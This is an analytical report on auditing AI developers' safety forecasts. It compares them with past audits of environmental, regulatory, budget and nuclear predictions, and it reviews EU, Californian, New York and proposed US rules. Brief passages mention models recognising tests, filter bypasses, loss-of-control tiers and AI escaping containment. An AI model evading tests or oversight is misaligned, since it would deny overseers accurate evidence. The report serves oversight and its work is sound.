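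OpenAI has begun to explain its measurements in more detail. *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people actively look for bad behaviour. It also discusses the limits of each method, including whether models recognise that they are being tested. Because OpenAI both simulates deployment and monitors real use, it could use a simulation to forecast how often a new model will break its instructions, publish the forecast at release, and report the observed rate three months later. Outsiders could then compare the two rates to judge how far to trust the simulations.

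### A proposal for auditors

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a more formal system in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Independent auditors with deep but secure access to confidential information would verify developers' claims about safety and security, and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. The proposal sets out four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that should work even if a company tries to deceive the auditor.

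Such levels would help readers compare reviews. METR judged the risk "low" both in its October review of one internal document and in its November review of extensive company data, but it had much more evidence in November. A standard label would make this difference clear to someone who read only the headlines.

An auditor can verify only what a developer has claimed. Cotra worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse" while companies' claims are so loose and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Her objection is strongest for ratings such as "low" and weaker for narrower expectations, such as whether a filter will survive a particular test, because the company and the auditor can agree on how to measure those first.

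To check predictions, auditors would also have to start earlier and stay longer than for an ordinary audit. They would agree on the wording with the developer and keep a dated copy. At the deadline, they would need access to the results even if the developer had since hired another auditor. An auditor working this way would have asked Anthropic in February whether its jailbreak goal included chemical weapons, and in April whether the first phase of its security project included physical controls.

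Anthropic's forthcoming policy proposal on embedded evaluators is meant to cover the evaluators' funding, access and independence. The METR staff inside Anthropic could try the arrangement sooner. For example, before the January deadline for automating attack investigations, Anthropic and METR could agree on how many hours of human work count as "minimal".

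## What other fields found when they audited their predictions

AI developers' predictions are too new for anyone to know whether grading them improves later ones. Other fields have longer records. Since the 1970s, researchers and governments have checked what officials and engineers predicted about dams, pollution rules, public borrowing and nuclear accidents. Many of the predictions were too vague to check, and many promised checks never happened.

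### Environmental impact statements

Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to publish an environmental impact statement before starting a major project such as a dam or a highway. The agency uses it to predict the project's effects on rivers, wildlife, traffic, jobs and much else. Agencies wrote 10,475 of these statements in the first decade. Paul Culhane led a team that checked the predictions in 29 of them (his paper is in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management*, 1987).

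The team drew 150 statements at random from those filed between 1974 and 1978, then chose 29 covering different kinds of projects, preferring projects old enough to provide five years of results. These contained 1,105 predictions. Fewer than a quarter of the predictions included a number, and only one gave a numerical probability. Almost two-thirds were purely verbal.

Officials predicted that schools in St Paul, Minnesota, had "sufficient capacity" for the children from a new housing development. Enrolment at the local school had fallen from almost 600 to about 300, so the prediction would have held for any number of new children up to about 300. Officials made a much firmer prediction about a housing estate near a firing range in Virginia, writing that there was "no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". In April 1983, military police hit several of the houses and yards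 with a few dozen stray bullets.

Culhane's team compared 239 of the predicted effects with what had happened.

| Result | Effects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the prediction, or right in substance | 69 | 29% |
| Not contradicted, mostly because the prediction was vague | 85 | 36% |
| Partly wrong, disputed or hard to detect | 65 | 27% |
| Clearly wrong, or a harm that officials missed or badly understated | 20 | 8% |

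Culhane deliberately called the predictions "not inaccurate" rather than accurate. That conclusion depends on how one treats the 85 cases in the second row. Without them, officials were right about 69 of 154 effects, or 45%.

When officials got the size of an effect wrong, they usually overestimated it (25 cases, against 10 underestimates). Economic predictions were the least accurate of the main types. The Army Corps of Engineers justified deepening a Massachusetts harbour by predicting that this would let larger tankers use it. The number of deep-draught ships then fell from 30–50 a year to 15–25, because the main customer for large tankers, a power station, had closed. Predictions about controversial effects, which the public most needs to be able to trust, did even worse, and none earned the team's top rating.

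Later auditors also found many predictions too vague to check. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, published in 2000, covers 865 predictions from 28 British projects. The auditors could check only 488 of them (56%), and judged 79% of those, or 44% of the total, accurate or nearly accurate. In Australia, numerical and testable predictions about important effects had an average accuracy of 44% by 1991. That figure measures how close the predictions came, so it isn't comparable with the British one. Accuracy was 53% where the effects were as severe as predicted or milder, but only 33% where they were worse, so the errors were larger on average when predictions understated the severity.

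American agencies were better at keeping promises than at predicting effects. Culhane's team checked 35 promised mitigation measures and found that 22 closely matched the promise. Mitigation also had the highest average rating in the audit. But for many of these measures, the team only had to check whether the agency had done what it promised, not whether the measure had worked.

A 1992 audit of artificial waterways in Western Australia, described in *Environmental auditing*, checked separately whether developers had met the legal conditions, whether their predictions had come true, and whether the assessment procedure as a whole had worked. Anthropic's promised yearly check of procedure is closest to the first of these, the check on legal conditions.

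Culhane did not think that agencies should put numbers on everything. Peter Duinker, another contributor to the same volume, argued that a prediction is "better quantitative and wrong than qualitative and untestable". Culhane replied that Congress had wanted agencies to think about consequences and to expose their plans to criticism, which they can do without numbers. The school prediction was sensible even though an auditor could not use it. The same is true of much of what AI developers write in their risk reports, where a clear description of a threat can help readers even if nobody can score it. However, Culhane accepted that a prediction nobody can quantify is useless for calculating whether a project's benefits exceed its costs. That limitation matters for AI developers too, because they claim to weigh benefits against risks when they release a model.

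AI developers should find it easier than these agencies to collect the evidence. Culhane's team could not find adequate information on nearly three in ten of the effects it examined, most often physical ones, because nobody had measured them. A developer can log its models' traffic from the first day. But a developer may replace a model within months, while a dam stays in place for decades, so an auditor who waited for five years of results would be assessing a model that few people still used.

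### The predicted cost of regulations

American agencies must estimate what a major regulation will cost before they adopt it. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared such estimates with later assessments for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and safety at work. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated only three. According to a 1999 draft of the paper, an estimate counted as accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it or within the agency's own margin of error.

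One reason for the overestimates is that people adapt. American officials expected a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but the farmers found other ways to comply and had to destroy only three. Officials also expected equipment called scrubbers to remove 80% to 85% of the sulphur dioxide from power stations' smoke, but it removed about 95%.

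But some rules cost less because they achieved less. Harrington and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented rule for 100 factories, each of which emits 100 units of pollution a day. The agency expects each factory to spend $200,000 and cut its emissions to 25 units, so the forecast is

$20 million ÷ (100 × 75 units) ≈ $2,667 per unit removed.

If the factories spend the money but only get down to 50 units, the true figure is

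$20 million ÷ (100 × 50 units) = $4,000 per unit removed.

An auditor who checked only the total cost would judge the agency's prediction accurate, even though the public got a third less for its money. Harrington and colleagues found that the two main American agencies overestimated cost per unit about as often as they underestimated it. The agencies' errors in total cost came largely from misjudging how much pollution or exposure the rules would remove, which suggests that they also overestimated the benefits.

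The sample could include only rules that someone had already studied, so it was not random. Eight of the 25 rules in the draft used market incentives such as tradable permits, which are rare among regulations but leave a record of prices that economists can use. The agencies had overestimated costs for at least seven of those eight, so a more representative sample might show less overestimation.

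More recent comparisons of American federal rules also found more overestimates than underetimates, both for costs (six to two) and for benefits (ten to six). *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) reviewed 28 studies of 13 Environmental Protection Agency rules. For nearly 70% of the rules, companies had complied in ways substantially different from what the agency expected.

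The agency's forecast was too pessimistic because companies found cheaper ways to cut pollution. People will adapt to AI safeguards too, but this will probably make forecasts too optimistic, because a forecast based on known attacks misses the easier ways around a filter that attackers find later.

AI companies are also likely to correct different mistakes than regulatory agencies do. If an agency greatly underestimates the cost of a rule, the industry complains before the rule is adopted, but few people have as strong a reason to point out an overestimate. In an AI company, staff who want to release a model have a strong reason to challenge an estimate that makes it look too dangerous. The people harmed by an estimate that is too low are mostly outside the company and cannot see the evidence.

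### Reviews that did not take place

Independent researchers did most of these studies. Harrington and colleagues point out that American agencies had no legal duty and little incentive to check their own estimates, and that the results could embarrass them. Every administration since President Carter's has urged agencies to review old regulations. According to Fraas and colleagues, these reviews have rarely compared actual costs and benefits with the original estimates, and have mostly not become routine.

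British law normally requires ministers who introduce a regulation that affects business either to commit to reviewing it within five years or to publish a reason for not doing so. Gibson and Kenche (2024), in *Are regulations achieving their objectives?*, report that fewer than 40% of reviews were completed on time. The Office for Environmental Protection found that the environment department, Defra, had missed the deadline for 49 of the 56 reviews of environmental laws it had to carry out, as reported in Local Government Lawyer's *Regulator criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews*. The other seven were not yet due.

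Between the start of 2021 and February 2025, the same departments sent the independent Regulatory Policy Committee 140 advance assessments of regulations to check, but only 30 reviews of regulations already in force, according to the committee's *Defra improves performance on post implementation reviews but other departments lag behind* (2025). Gibson and Kenche attribute the neglect to the small political reward for reviewing an old rule, the priority given to newer work and the fear of exposing past failures. Stephen Gibson chairs the committee, so he knows the departments' reasons well, though he also has a stake in getting more reviews done.

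Most rich countries require less review of their laws than Britain does. The OECD's *Ex post evaluation* reports that seven of its 38 member countries require periodic reviews of all primary laws, four require them for all major laws, thirteen require them for some laws, and fourteen have no requirement. Without a requirement, governments may choose what to review for political reasons or wait until a regulation has failed.

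Most British reviews were late even though the law required them, and AI developers could neglect a voluntary promise to look back even more easily. The British five-year deadline would also be far too long for AI. Under it, a review of Anthropic's sixfold safety buffer from September 2023 would come due in September 2028, almost four years after the company dropped the buffer.

### Budget forecasts

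The British government set up the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010 to make official forecasts independently of ministers. A 2011 law requires the OBR to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. It publishes these assessments in its *Forecast Evaluation Report* and keeps a database of old forecasts so that anyone can repeat the assessment.

The OBR compares its forecasts for growth, taxes, spending and borrowing with the official statistics, then breaks down the errors by cause. Suppose it forecast borrowing of £100 billion and the government borrowed £120 billion. Of the difference, £12 billion might come from tax cuts that ministers announced after the forecast, £5 billion from a weaker economy and £3 billion from misjudging how much tax the economy would yield. The OBR has to base its forecasts on the government's stated policies, so it counts only the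 last two parts, £8 billion, as its own error.

The OBR's best-known error concerned productivity, the amount that workers produce per hour. For years it expected productivity growth to return to about 2% a year, its rate before the 2008 financial crisis. The OBR's own evaluations repeatedly showed that this recovery had not come. In its October 2017 evaluation, it said it would become more pessimistic, and the next month it cut its forecast of productivity growth by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year. Over five years, that cut lowers the forecast size of the economy by about 3.5% (1.007⁵ ≈ 1.035). In November 2025 it cut its medium-term assumption again, from 1.3% to 1%.

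The OBR first corrected its forecasts after about six years of published misses. It had a reasonable argument for waiting, because the weakness might have been a temporary result of the crisis. An AI company that expects progress to slow down, or attackers to give up, could find an equally reasonable argument for waiting each year. A company could guard against this by stating in advance how many misses in the same direction would make it change its method.

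Another review, in 2024, led to a change in procedure. The OBR investigated why its March forecast for departments' spending had been too low, and found that the Treasury had known of about £9.5 billion of pressure on that year's budgets but had not disclosed it. The Treasury accepted all ten of the OBR's recommendations for giving the forecasters better information. The annual evaluation could have shown only that the forecast was wrong, and to find out why, the OBR needed to see what the Treasury had known in March. An outside auditor of an AI developer would need the same kind of access, including to the internal forecasts that OpenAI uses but does not publish.

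AI developers could copy the way the OBR breaks down its errors. If a filter failed more often than predicted, the developer could report how many failures came from new kinds of attack, from known kinds, and from traffic the filter never screened. The OBR's forecasts are easier to audit, though, because it forecasts the same quantities every year and a separate statistics office measures them. AI developers also profit when their models look safe, and the OBR has no similar incentive to make the budget look healthy.

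### Nuclear accidents

Nuclear engineers predict events much closer to the ones that worry AI developers. They list the ways a reactor could fail, estimate the probability of each step and combine the results. The Rasmussen report, a 1975 study for the American nuclear regulator, put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

By the time of the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Three accidents had melted or destroyed much of a core: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima itself, where three reactors melted. At the Rasmussen rate one would expect 14,500/20,000 ≈ 0.73 accidents, and the chance of three or more is

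P(X ≥ 3) = 1 − e^(−0.725) × (1 + 0.725 + 0.725²/2) ≈ 3.7%.

This is fairly strong evidence that one in 20,000 was too low as a world average, but it does not show that the engineers were wildly wrong. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency set a target for existing plants of one severe accident in 10,000 reactor-years, and at that rate the chance of three or more accidents would be about 18%.

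The Rasmussen study also covered only two American reactors, neither similar to Chernobyl's. American power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years with one core melt. The study's rate implies about an 18% chance of at least one melt in 4,000 reactor-years, so the American record alone is only weak evidence against the study. After half a century, people can still argue that the evidence supports the study or contradicts it, depending on which reactors they count.

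The American nuclear regulator has counted precursors to accidents since 1979. When equipment fails or operators make a mistake, its analysts calculate how likely core damage would have been, given what had already gone wrong. They record the event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The analysts put the added probability of core damage at about six in a thousand.

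The first precursor study covered events from 1969 to 1979 and implied a few cases of severe core damage per thousand reactor-years, tens of times the Rasmussen rate. The industry disputed this and produced a far lower estimate. But the two sides were arguing about particular events at particular plants, which is more useful than arguing about an overall rate of one in 20,000.

Counting precursors helps only if someone acts on them. In September 1977, a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that built the reactor warned his colleagues about the mistake, but the warning did not reach other plants in time. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake with the same kind of valve, and about half the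 core melted. OpenAI similarly failed to heed a warning sign before the Hugging Face break-in.

John Downer, a sociologist who studies how experts establish that technologies are safe, argued in *Disowning Fukushima* (2014) that risk assessment kept its credibility after the disaster because people explained the failure away. He described four ways they did this. Some said the accident was consistent with the estimates, since a rare event has to happen eventually. Others said it revealed nothing about reactors elsewhere, which had different designs and regulators. A third group blamed people who had broken the rules, and a fourth accepted that the old assessments were flawed but said experts had now fixed them.

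Each of these explanations can be true. In 2008, engineers at the company that ran Fukushima calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. The plant's defences were designed for 5.7 metres, and managers put off acting on the result. That was a failure of management, but an estimate of how often real power stations have accidents has to account for managers who delay. Together, the four explanations could excuse almost any accident, so the estimates would never have to change.

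Defenders of risk assessment can reply that Fukushima did lead to new hazard estimates and changes at plants. In 2012, the American regulator told every nuclear plant to recalculate its flood and earthquake hazards and ordered them to prepare portable equipment for keeping fuel cool in an extreme emergency. Japan replaced its regulator and made reactors meet stricter rules before they could restart. Defenders also say that engineers use risk models mainly to find a plant's weak points, which a model can do well even if its final probability is wrong.

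This reply answers the charge that nobody learned anything, but it is less convincing as a defence of the final probabilities, which governments have used to reassure the public. Before Fukushima, analysts had mostly assessed one reactor at a time, although a single wave could disable several. Analysts can recalculate the height of the wave without discovering what else they omitted.

An AI developer can rule out such excuses in advance by stating, along with its estimate, which systems the estimate covers, whether it includes mistakes by staff, and how many incidents would show that it was too low. When Anthropic found the gap in its biological-weapons filters, nothing it had written beforehand required it to raise its old risk rating. It could have said that the filters had worked wherever they were running. Developers will have more trouble copying nuclear engineers' calculations, because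 those rely on decades of data on how often valves and pumps fail, and because an AI system, unlike a reactor, can learn new ways to escape its containment.

### When an audit changed what people did

The British committee had complained about late reviews since 2021 with limited success. In April 2025, at the government's request, it published a list of all 85 overdue reviews by department (*RPC publishes league table of departments lagging on regulatory evaluation*, 2025). It also asked the heads of the eight departments with the longest lists to commit to clearing them, and published their answers. By July the transport department had completed 26 of its 36 overdue reviews, according to the committee's *Update on progress against Departments' evaluation commitments* (2025), and by December the total across all departments had fallen to 47.

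Then the improvement nearly stopped. In May 2026, 47 reviews were still overdue. The committee explained in *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026) that other reviews were becoming overdue as fast as departments finished the old ones. The energy department had missed two deadlines it had set for itself. The housing department had six overdue reviews and promised to finish them by November. Gibson (2026) reports in *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations* that on 24 November the department still had six, and the total number overdue was 40.

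Publicity probably contributed to the early fall, but Defra, the department that improved most, had promised in March 2023 to clear its backlog of 56 reviews, two years before the list appeared. By May 2026 it had one review left, which was already drafted. The committee recommended that other departments copy Defra's guidance for policy staff and its regular internal reporting. An AI developer could similarly make a named employee responsible for each forecast and tell the board which ones are overdue.

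In Australia, departments complete close to 100% of required reviews. Gibson and Kenche attribute this to pressure from the prime minister on colleagues who are late. Australia also requires fewer reviews, mainly of rules that have a large effect on the economy or that ministers adopted without a proper assessment. AI developers have nobody to apply similar pressure, unless a regulator or a company's own board does so. But they could likewise choose a few important forecasts and review all of them.

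Finishing a review does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. The Regulatory Policy Committee complains in *From review to reform* that reviewers too often find a regulation working less well than it should "and yet nothing changes". The OBR is under more pressure to learn, because it must soon forecast the same quantities again and face the same critics. Banks have an even stronger reason to learn, because their capital requirements rise when their loss forecasts fail too often. An agency that has finished a dam faces almost no consequences if it ignores an audit of its predictions.

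There is also weak evidence that scrutiny before publication helps. In the draft by Harrington and colleagues, agencies overestimated the total cost of all five federal rules adopted before the White House expanded its oversight of regulation in 1981. Of the eleven later rules with a clear result, they overestimated five, underestimated two and got four about right. The samples are tiny, and agencies may just have gained experience. Their estimates of cost per unit did not improve.

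Fraas and colleagues think thorough reviews will remain difficult unless agencies plan them when they adopt a rule, including which outcomes to study and which method and data to use. Before release, the developer of an AI filter would have to choose the test questions and give an outside laboratory the right to test a stored copy.

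## What the law asks developers to forecast and review

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI must forecast when their models will become more dangerous. They can keep the forecasts confidential, and nobody has to score them afterwards. California and New York require developers to publish a good deal about risk, but not forecasts.

### The European duty to estimate

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code that explains how. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. The 21 full signatories include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, and xAI has signed the safety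 chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed, so they have to comply in some other way.

Measure 1.1 of the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires each signatory's framework to contain "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest systemic risk tier that any of its models has reached. A systemic risk tier is the Code's version of a capability threshold. Each company defines its own tiers, but they must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached.

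Companies must set tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Each company must therefore provide at least four estimates. For any other systemic risk it identifies, a company may use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable, and it then does not have to provide an estimate for that risk.

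An estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The company must justify it and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Anthropic's remark that its models might automate top research teams "as soon as early 2027" would probably fall short, because it gives only the start of a range.

A company must estimate when it will "have" such a model, which may be months before it releases one. This makes the estimate more useful as a warning but harder for outsiders to check, since only the company may know when it has the model.

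A range of dates is also easy to make safe. A company that writes "between 2027 and 2040" will probably be right and will have told the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, almost nothing. Statisticians deal with this by scoring the width of a range as well as its accuracy. For a range that the forecaster gives an 80% chance of containing the date,

interval score = width + 10 × distance by which the date falls outside the range,

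and lower is better. Suppose three companies each give an 80% range, and each crosses its next tier after six months. The first said 12 to 36 months and scores 24 + 10 × 6 = 84. The second said 3 to 63 months and scores 60. The third said 4 to 16 months and scores 12. The formula needs the 80%, however, and companies do not have to attach a probability to a range.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company could meet the duty with a forecast that someone could score. METR wrote it for an imaginary developer and left blanks for the numbers. The developer states the probability that it will exceed its highest hacking tier within a given number of months, and gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the date. The sample tier is also measurable, because a model reaches it by succeeding half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human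 expert eight hours. The form has no space for an outside judge or for last year's estimate.

Companies also have a reason to estimate late dates for dangerous models. Under the Code, a signatory that can reasonably foresee a risk soon becoming unacceptable must add protections or restrict the model before going further. A company that predicts a dangerous model within three months therefore gives the AI Office grounds to ask whether its protections are ready. This is a sensible use of a forecast, but it gives companies a reason to be vague about the near future.

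### What companies must revisit

Signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. In the report, they must justify why the risks are acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". This list is the closest the Code comes to Popper's demand that people say what would prove them wrong. For a biology filter, a company might list the discovery of a reusable jailbreak or of traffic that the filter does not screen.

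The company should update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" if a listed condition occurs, after a serious incident or near miss, or when new developments suggest that its risk assessment was materially inaccurate. The update must include a log of what changed and why, but the company does not have to calculate how wrong its assessment was or say whether its earlier errors were in the same direction.

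For its most capable models, a signatory must also provide an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is about as safe as one already assessed. Because of the last two exceptions, a company that releases models quickly may never have to review an old one.

For the six months ahead, each model report must also describe how the company intends to develop the model, how later versions may differ in capabilities and behaviour, and which new protections it plans. The description only has to be "high-level", but an official who kept the reports could still compare each description with the next model.

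A company must assess the framework itself every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. It must check whether the framework suits its models as they are now and as it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months, and whether it has followed the framework. A company could pass both checks after a year in which all four of its timeline estimates were wrong, provided that it had updated them.

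A year is also a long time to rely on such an estimate. In six months, OpenAI went from its first High model in cybersecurity to one that might be Critical. The Code partly allows for this, because a likely material change in a model's capabilities is one of the grounds for an early assessment.

Past accuracy comes up only in connection with safety margins. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a margin for the limits of its assessments, and the Code gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example of what to consider. On this reasoning, a company that had repeatedly predicted dangerous capabilities would arrive later than they did would need a wider margin, but it would have to compare its past forecasts with what happened to know this.

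Much of the evidence needed for a later check should exist. Signatories must make best efforts to collect information for the timeline estimates while their models are in use. They must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, including results, for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. Their reports on serious incidents must include relevant patterns from monitoring, such as counts of near misses, the precursor events that nuclear regulators use.

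### Pooled forecasts

On 27 March 2026, the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office, discussed having companies forecast together. Each company would answer the same questions, perhaps twice a year, and someone would combine the answers without naming the companies. The companies asked what this would mean for their compliance with the Code.

Under the text, a signatory's estimates "may take into account" forecasts and surveys produced with other companies, so a pooled forecast can be an input. But it seems each company must still produce an estimate for its own models and give its own reasons.

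The AI Office does not appear to have announced a decision. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes the Taskforce's 17 July meeting without mentioning pooled forecasts. At the meeting, the AI Office discussed studying how people use models after release. It also discussed clauses that let a company take more risk if a competitor deploys a potentially unsafe system, and said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

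Pooling forecasts would probably make companies more candid. A company that expected to build a Critical model by spring could say so without alarming its customers, informing its rivals or attracting press coverage. The combined forecast might also be more accurate than most of the individual ones, as it was in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

But an average can hide the answer that matters most. Suppose five companies state the probability that they will cross a shared hacking threshold within a year, and they answer 5%, 10%, 10%, 15% and 80%. The average is 24% and the median is 10%. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one company crosses is

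1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.20 ≈ 87%.

A government that saw only the average might think it had several years to prepare. Asking each company when the first developer would cross the threshold would help, although the best-informed company's forecast would then be only one of five.

As with pooled track records, nobody could tell which company had misjudged its own model, so a company that always understated its progress could keep doing so for years.

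Publishing an average would give companies little anonymity because there are so few of them. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it. In the example, the company that answered 80% could calculate from the 24% average that the other four had answered 10% on average, (5 × 24 − 80) ÷ 4, and conclude that it was far ahead of them. Publishing the median or a rough range would reveal less.

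The companies would also need a common threshold. Each signatory now defines its own tiers, so "when will you exceed your highest tier?" is a different question for each company, and an average of the answers would mean very little. Agreeing on one test may be the most valuable part of the idea, even if nobody pools the results.

### Looking for the estimates

Signatories must give the AI Office their full frameworks within five business days of approving them. They need to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove commercially sensitive information, and a forecast of when a company will have its next breakthrough is an obvious candidate.

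OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, is the public summary of its EU framework. It describes OpenAI's risk tiers, an assessment at least every 12 months, and a decision every six months on whether to update its model reports. The summary contains no estimate of when OpenAI will exceed a tier, though the full version may.

If it does, the AI Office can already check the hacking estimate. OpenAI's third and highest hacking tier has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold that Astra met. An estimate of "one to two years" made in May would have been badly wrong, and one of "three to nine months" would have been impressive. The public does not know whether OpenAI made either forecast.

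If Astra has reached the third and highest of OpenAI's hacking tiers, OpenAI has no higher tier to forecast until it writes one, which the Code requires it to do. Several of OpenAI's other targets could also change. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory, and says the same of its tiers for loss of control, except for the risks of AI that improves itself.

Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal requirements. According to Anthropic's announcement, the framework covers risk tiers, mitigations, protection against model theft and incident response. The announcement does not mention timeline estimates.

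Someone at the AI Office also has to read the estimates. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting warned that "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They asked the Commission to create a foresight unit with strong technical staff. Such a unit could easily compare each company's old estimates with its new model reports, since it would have both.

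### What happens to a company that is wrong

The European Commission has said that its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code, so a signatory that left out its estimates would risk enforcement. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

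A company should have little to fear if its honest estimate turns out to be wrong, because the Code states that information about future developments "will be understood as subject to change". However, the Act allows fines for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information in answer to a formal request. A company could therefore be fined if it answered such a request by telling the AI Office that a development was three years away while its own staff were planning for it in six months.

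The arrangement depends on companies staying in it, and according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. A small amendment could require companies to show each new estimate beside the old one, with the outcome.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they set and assess capability thresholds, apply mitigations, use outside assessors and decide when to revise the framework. They must review it at least once a year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment with each new frontier model.

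None of this requires a forecast. The law covers a developer's approach to thresholds, which the developer can describe fully without saying when it expects to cross one.

But developers must also comply with the frameworks they publish. If a company wrote in its SB 53 framework that it would publish ten forecasts a year and score them, California could enforce that promise until the company changed the framework. Anthropic has kept its more ambitious promises outside this rule by using a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and describing its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A developer can also comply easily by promising little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave scores ranging from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere.

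SB 53 also bans developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. The ban should also cover voluntary risk reports and roadmaps, because it is not limited to documents the law requires. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

Suppose a developer says there is a 10% chance that an outsider will get past its biology filter within a year, and someone does so in March. The bypass alone should not mean the developer breached the ban. But if internal emails showed that its own team had put the chance at 60%, the statement would look misleading and the good-faith exemption would not apply.

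A careless forecast is a harder case. The developer might sincerely believe its 10% forecast without having looked at test results that suggested 60%. It would have acted in good faith but perhaps not reasonably, and the exemption requires both.

Statements about the present carry more legal risk than forecasts. Anthropic published its "very low" rating for simpler biological weapons in February 2026, after the law took effect but before it found the gap in its filters. The fact that it didn't know about the gap is evidence of good faith. Whether the rating was reasonable would depend on how carefully a developer should check that its filters are running. If Anthropic had instead published a 90% probability that an outside laboratory would find the filters running on all traffic, the forecast would have been poor but probably legally safer than the rating.

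TensorFeed puts the maximum penalty, which the state's attorney general enforces, at $1 million per violation. That is small for a company with billions in revenue, though a public finding that it had misled people about catastrophic risk would hurt the company more than the fine. The ban on misleading statements may also discourage forecasting, because a developer that publishes no probabilities cannot be accused of publishing misleading ones.

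New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. The attorney general can sue developers that fail to report or that make false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act penalises false statements and does not require predictions, so it would be hard to punish a developer for an honest forecast that proved wrong.

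The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and issue yearly reports. The department already supervises banks and could borrow the practice of backtesting from bank supervision if developers gave it forecasts to test.

### Bills before Congress

Three main proposals were before the US Congress in early December 2026, and none is law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would leave stronger state laws in place and set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones.

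Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Each approval would be the regulator's own prediction, and a public list of approvals and later incidents would let others check its judgement.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would be well placed to record what a company expects of its next model and compare that with how the model turns out. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Underestimating a risk would cost a developer money even if it had never published an estimate, so it would have a reason to forecast accurately in private but no reason to share the result.

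Under the SAFE AI Act, the government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. To apply such a limit, officials would need an agreed measure of capability and a normal rate of progress, and Anthropic's definition of a doubling lacks both. A developer would have to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, or risk building one that broke the limit.

Anthropic's proposal for government rules, *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), calls for developers to test for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators and disclose results, risks and incidents "on an ongoing basis". Regular disclosure would make it easier to compare successive risk estimates, but someone would still have to be responsible for comparing them.

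| Law or bill | Must a developer make a prediction? | Must it publish the prediction? | Does anyone have to check it later? | Does anything follow from being wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, for at least four risks | Only in a summary, if at all | No scoring; the company must keep its estimates up to date | Not for an honest error; fines are possible for leaving estimates out or misleading the Commission |
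| California, SB 53 | No | No, but it must publish its framework and risk summaries | No; it must review the framework yearly | Not if the statement was honest and reasonable; otherwise up to $1 million per violation |
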